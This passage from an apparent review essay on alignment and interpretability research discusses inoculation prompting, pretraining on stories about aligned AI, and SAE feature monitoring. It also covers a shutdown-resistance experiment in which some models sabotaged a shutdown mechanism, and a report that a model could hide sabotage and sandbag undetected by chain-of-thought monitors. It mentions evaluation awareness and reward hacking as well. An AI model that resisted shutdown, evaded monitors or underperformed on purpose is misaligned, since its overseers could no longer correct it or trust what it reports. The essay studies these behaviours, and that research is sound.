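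They also used the dataset of harmless personal answers that together fit only Hitler, this time with questions that specified an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one, which they left out of the analysis. The others almost never answered as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the instruction was put back. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt brought the Hitler persona back.

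Two features of Anthropic's training may explain why inoculation worked better there. First, the model learns from its own answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the original inoculation prompt after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Second, Claude's training includes written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 3.1% of the time after training on answers with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. The reasoning itself probably accounts for only part of that drop, because the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the markers around it.

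These cues can occur in ordinary use, though they may seem artificial. A model that learns to cheat in coding environments will then do much of its work in coding environments, where the cue would be present. Dubiński and colleagues also point out that a tester who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess the right cue.

### Stories about AI

Developers can also try to change the characters a model learns before it becomes an assistant. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI role models to the training data. They cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Descriptions of an AI can therefore affect how a model behaves when it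 plays that AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made the aligned choice in one model's documents and the misaligned choice in the other's.

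Each test question gave the model two options. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
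|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% suggests weak preferences more than bad ones. The second column is the fairer test because the model was trained on about 2,800 documents about each situation in the first. Stories about AI behaving well still had a large effect in the second column, while stories about AI behaving badly had none. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as unfavourable, so we can't attribute the improvement to the removal of negative portrayals alone.

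The benefit persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad stories also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has already learned it well. If so, removing every example of bad behaviour from the training data could be a mistake.

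The researchers also got most of the benefit by adding good stories only in the last 10% of training, and the average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points. But a multiple-choice test of what a small model predicts an AI would choose doesn't show what a large model would do with access to a company's files.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants, presents Claude as a new kind of entity that needn't resemble the AIs of fiction. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to expect such descriptions to help. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues trained a model on documents about a badly behaved character and then trained it to show some of that character's habits. The model picked up the character's other habits without further training. Hubinger hopes the same would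 work for good traits, so that developers could train the ones that are easy to check and the model would pick up the rest.

OpenAI has also changed its pre-training data. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The description is too general to tell whether the changes involved stories about AI.

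### Features in pre-release audits

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include tests of what happens inside the model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training and examines how the model behaves when researchers suppress its representations of being evaluated. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored features to follow up cases where the model had deceived by omission. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE features and two other interpretability methods as practical tools it was experimenting with.

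The process was more systematic for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of that model's system card, describes an automated system that monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress. It regularly sampled post-training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature was unusually active. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, the threshold was the 99th percentile, and the flagged transcripts included strategic manipulation and attempts to bypass security. In one case, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

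The system caught real problems, but we can't infer from them how many it missed. If the percentile is calculated over the same transcripts, the system will flag the top 1% however well the model behaves. In a sample of 100,000 transcripts, that is 1,000 flags per feature, and someone still has to find out which ones matter. Few confirmed problems could mean that the model is safe or that its misbehaviour activates other features. Anthropic reports that monitoring found no sandbagging, malicious actions or evasion of oversight in Claude Opus 5, and either explanation could account for that result.

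Anthropic chose the concepts in advance, which makes unfamiliar misbehaviour hard to catch. For example, the toxic persona feature's activation hardly rose in OpenAI's models trained on flawed human data, even when their answers scored as misaligned. The Mythos Preview investigation also found that positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. A system that monitored only guilt and deception could therefore miss the positive emotions that precede a destructive action, such as deleting something important.

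To detect misalignment, OpenAI relies heavily on what its models write and do. It monitors the full record of each internal task in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). OpenAI's *Safety overview* says misalignment monitoring also covers all tool use by outside customers. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

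However, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose undetected and sometimes hide sabotage. So Astra may get fewer flags partly because it reveals less, although OpenAI's other tests also found it better at respecting security restrictions. OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

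Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it, which is a strong practical reason to monitor features. Conditional misalignment limits what such monitoring can do before release, though. If a bad persona's features activate only in response to a certain cue, an audit without that cue will miss them, so the monitor would have to keep running while customers use the model.

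### Which changes needed the features?

Inoculation prompting didn't depend on anyone finding a persona feature. Betley and colleagues' comparison with insecure code that users had requested had already suggested it. Tan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't touch the model's internals, and Wichers and colleagues were trying to solve the older problem of training signals that reward the wrong thing. The work on stories about AI also began with a worry about behaviour, that models might come to act like the AI described in their training data.

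One technique does depend on internal directions. Chen and colleagues add a direction for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during training, so that the weights shift less toward that trait. This is a form of inoculation that uses a direction instead of a sentence in the prompt. Kaczér and colleagues tested it against emergent misalignment using an "evil" direction, but found that the best defence was to mix carefully chosen ordinary examples into the training data. Dubiński and colleagues note that this kind of steering isn't common in production training.

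Feature monitoring depends on interpretability tools, which existed before the toxic persona was found. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Templeton and colleagues found features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm in a Claude model and used them to change its behaviour. Safety researchers were also concerned about deception and reward hacking long before 2025. The persona findings gave developers a reason to watch for traits that aren't dangerous in themselves, such as sarcasm, because the features for these traits can become more active when a model is learning to give harmful advice.

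## Do these cases favour studying internals without a threat in mind?

Anyone who starts from a threat can only look for what they can already describe, and Anthropic's monitoring system has the same limitation. Nobody had described attention sinks or massive activations as a danger before researchers came across them. This is a reason to study networks with no particular threat in mind, though a weaker one than it seems.

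### What a list of threats leaves out

The case for open-ended study is stronger if future systems will differ in kind from present ones. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) takes this idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that changes in quantity can produce new and unexpected phenomena. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. The essay belongs to a series, *More Is Different for AI*, which argues that machine learning systems have already changed in kind as they grew and that we should expect them to do so again. If so, a list of threats written today will miss those that arise from the next change.

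But a list of internal findings can go out of date in the same way. Much of what researchers learned about attention sinks in Llama 2 doesn't apply to a model with gated attention, because such a model has almost none. Steinhardt's series also leaves room for imagining scenarios, since it treats thought experiments as one guide to future systems, alongside human beings and existing systems.

Barez and colleagues justify open-ended study by curiosity about complicated systems, a long-standing motive in science that doesn't depend on forecasts. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such study because researchers can read and change their internal states far more readily than those of a brain. A network trained on chess or Go may also find solutions that its developers could not have anticipated, and recovering them could teach people something about the game. These are good reasons to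 do the research, but satisfying curiosity and learning about games don't improve safety.

The Assistant Axis is a better example of curiosity that led to something useful for safety. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lu's team began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They stumbled on the main direction of variation between characters, and only later turned it into a way of resisting jailbreaks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mostly argues for choosing measurable tasks, but it concedes that this project might have gone nowhere if the team had tried to choose one at the start.

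### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published that document in December 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made. It now starts from the aim of ensuring things go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It then picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a "North Star", and a "proxy task" that researchers can test on today's models to see whether they are getting closer to that goal.

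Their main example is evaluation awareness. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue for simple methods tied to a concrete safety goal.

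The subtraction itself may have made Claude behave badly, for example because the direction also contained something related to misalignment. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened here but recommends checking for it.

The team's own experience with SAEs was another reason for the change. The researchers spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. After six months, the researchers had learned little about whether SAEs would be useful, and they learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false.

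They still recommend SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for. Two researchers they supervised were studying hallucinations and came across features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

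Time also matters, because Nanda's team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years and wants its work to pay off within about ten. The team therefore allows curiosity within limits. It advises researchers to start in a setting that resembles future systems, explore for about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether their insight is real. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

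Nanda's team considers toy models and very small language models unsuitable unless a project has an especially convincing goal. Nanda's own analysis of modular addition would have struggled to meet this standard. His team can reply that few models in 2022 did anything a safety researcher would urgently want explained, whereas Nanda more recently told 80,000 Hours that real examples of the hypothesised dangers were starting to appear. He wants interpretability researchers to study these examples and say whether people should be concerned.

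*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, so a few researchers changing their minds can noticeably alter what the field studies.

### What critics and reviewers have said since

Google DeepMind's team argues that curiosity-driven work attracts more people than its value warrants, so one more pragmatist would probably contribute more than one more explorer. One objection is that the most important discoveries come from exploration that nobody could have justified in advance. The team accepts that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much exploration the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. They also admit that it is hard to tell how many people are really attempting complete reverse-engineering.

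In the online comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic took the objection further and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Newton and Darwin might never have started if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the danger.

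Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for curiosity-driven research anyway, because we have forgotten the people who spent their lives following their curiosity without discovering anything important.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, makes a different criticism. It argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and a score on a task, because the score will crowd out the understanding. Nanda's team is aware of this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep asking how the task differs from the real goal, but that can be hard to know without the kind of understanding the critic wants to protect.

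Some people also dispute the claim that few internal findings have reached practice. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that register tokens improved image models. (Register tokens are extra tokens with no content, much like the learned sink token that Xiao and colleagues gave a language model.) These examples show that looking inside networks can be useful, though the resulting models performed better and were not necessarily safer.

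Barez and colleagues don't take a side. They write that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". They therefore also ask whether people could do each method's job without looking inside the model. People often can. For example, in many settings, prompting a model controls its behaviour better than more invasive methods do.

In their comparison, pragmatic work should have an impact soon and applies well to large models, but offers only medium protection against a model that deceives its examiners. They rate "ambitious" work, which aims at a complete causal explanation, as highly robust to deception, but they expect it to take a long time, and its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. The high rating therefore applies only to a complete explanation, which nobody has for a large model.

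This debate only partly overlaps with the question of whether to start from a threat. A researcher can attempt complete reverse-engineering because they fear deception. The engineers who named attention sinks were trying to keep a chatbot working through long conversations, not to guard against a threat or explain a whole network.

### The chess robot that won't switch off

The record of scenarios looks much better when we consider what they did predict. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. The robot needs no wish to survive, because a robot that is off plays no more chess, so by its own standards it should try to prevent this (Omohundro, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro extends the argument to almost any simple goal and derives other behaviours in the same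 way, such as gathering resources and refusing to have one's goal changed. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is now called *instrumental convergence*. Omohundro also said that the robot would try to break into other machines, and so described in advance something like the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later tested the prediction about shutdown. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, and people read this as confirming what Omohundro had written.

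Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a follow-up in a similar environment. The researchers began by reading what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning. It seemed unsure whether the problems or the shutdown had priority, so they varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
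| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

In the first row, the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including Gemini's attempts to save its work or submit its answers early, so 93% is not the rate at which it sabotaged the mechanism. The clear instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Palisade's own clearer instructions had left some resistance, and when DeepMind tested them, they worked less well than DeepMind's.

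Google DeepMind concludes that this environment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. A strong drive should have appeared when the models learned that they would be wiped, but the researchers don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. In many of its refusals, Gemini also seemed to suspect a trick. In 89% of the cases where it had been warned and still didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

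But Omohundro hadn't predicted a drive to survive for its own sake. Suppose a model values finishing its task at 10 and obeying a shutdown instruction at c. It will resist if c is less than 10. A clearer instruction raises c, and once the task is finished, the model gains nothing by resisting. All five rows of the table fit this reasoning. One commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argued that the models may well have seen that avoiding shutdown would help them but cared more about following explicit instructions. Another replied that this is only a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, since the models were trying to finish a particular task they had just been given, and that the experiment provides no evidence that training makes them protect themselves in general.

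The results fit Omohundro's prediction less well in another respect. He expected capable systems to treat restrictions as problems to solve and to have many ways round them, but one clear sentence was enough to restrain these models. His supporters can say that the models aren't yet capable enough, or that the sentence was the special care he had asked for. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the forecast harder to refute. The forecast was specific enough to suggest an experiment, and nobody wrote anything that specific about grokking or massive activations. However, it didn't say how capable a system would have to be or how much care would be enough.

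DeepMind's researchers found this out by reading the model's reasoning and changing its prompt, without looking at any activations. In a companion piece to its December statement, Google DeepMind lists a "science of misalignment", the rigorous investigation of why a model did something harmful, among the main uses of interpretability. Here, the researchers knew what to investigate because the threat had already been described, and the simplest methods were enough.

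### How the four cases were chosen

Grokking, attention sinks, massive activations and persona features are all famous, and famous findings are a poor sample of what researchers discover. Suppose researchers report 1,000 regularities inside networks, four become famous, and one of those four helps with safety. The success rate among the famous cases is 25%, but the rate across all 1,000 is 0.1% if none of the others helps and about 5% if 50 of them do. We can't estimate the overall rate by studying the four famous cases more carefully.

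Many findings have not been counted. Most of the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, for example, have no known use in safety. Other researchers have found a map of the board inside a network trained on the game Othello, and signs that language models plan ahead as they write. Google DeepMind cites both as unexpected discoveries made with interpretability tools. Nobody keeps a list of such findings and what became of them.

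The four cases also all surprised the people who found them. This makes the comparison with scenarios unfair, because a finding that somebody had clearly predicted would have been less surprising and less likely to be on the list. A list of evaluation awareness, shutdown resistance and reward hacking would instead strongly favour scenario-based analysis. Researchers had theorised about evaluation awareness for years, for example, and according to Google DeepMind, nobody observed more than minor signs of it before 2025. But that list would also be biased, because it would leave out all the threats that people described and nobody has ever seen.

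Steinhardt had the same problem with his argument that future systems will differ in kind, which rested mainly on four examples from the history of machine learning. In an *Appendix* to the series, he calls extrapolating from them "pretty sketchy". He couldn't tell whether they were the start of a trend or cherry-picked to tell a story. So he looked at how often such changes occur in other sciences, found that they are very common, especially in biology, and took that as his starting assumption for machine learning.

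Supporters of open-ended study could likewise ask how often curiosity-driven research has made other technologies safer. They would have to include failures as well as successes, unlike the commenter who cited Newton and Darwin. They would also need cases where people had little time, because a discovery that takes 50 years to become useful can't help with a system that arrives in five years.

Even taken at face value, the four cases don't all support open-ended study. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, but they were doing safety research. OpenAI then looked for persona features because it already knew the models were misbehaving. People with no threat in mind discovered grokking, attention sinks and massive activations, and these three have so far contributed less to alignment.

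That pattern suggests working close to a threat scenario while staying alert to results outside it. Four cases can't establish this, and at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Safety researchers are more likely than others to notice that a strange result matters for safety, and to have the time and money to follow it up. If an engineer had come across the insecure-code model first, they might have decided that the fine-tuning had broken it and started again.

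A fairer test would take every paper on network internals from a single year, record whether each began with a threat, an engineering problem or a puzzle, and check five years later which had changed how developers train or test models. The comparison would include failures as well as successes, and the resources spent on both. Exploration could still be the better approach despite a low success rate if its few successes were important enough.

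### A recent finding with no settled use

Such a test would have to include findings whose value nobody knows yet, such as the "global workspace" that researchers reported in language models in July 2026. The term comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In his theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and we become conscious of a piece of information when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. The workspace can hold only a little information at once.

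To count as a workspace, part of a model would have to hold a small selection of the model's information and make it widely available to the rest of the network. Finding a shared channel alone would not be new, because every transformer has a residual stream that all its layers can read.

It is not yet clear how useful this will be for alignment. If a model had to put a plan in its workspace before acting on it, an auditor might be able to read the plan there even when the model left it out of its written reasoning. That would be very useful because developers now rely heavily on reading what models write. But a model might also carry out a well-practised deception without using the workspace, much as people can drive a familiar route while thinking about something else. Researchers could investigate this by training a model to pursue a hidden goal, then giving one team of auditors access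 to the workspace and another only the model's written reasoning. If the first team did no better, the workspace might still matter to consciousness researchers or, as attention sinks did, to engineers.
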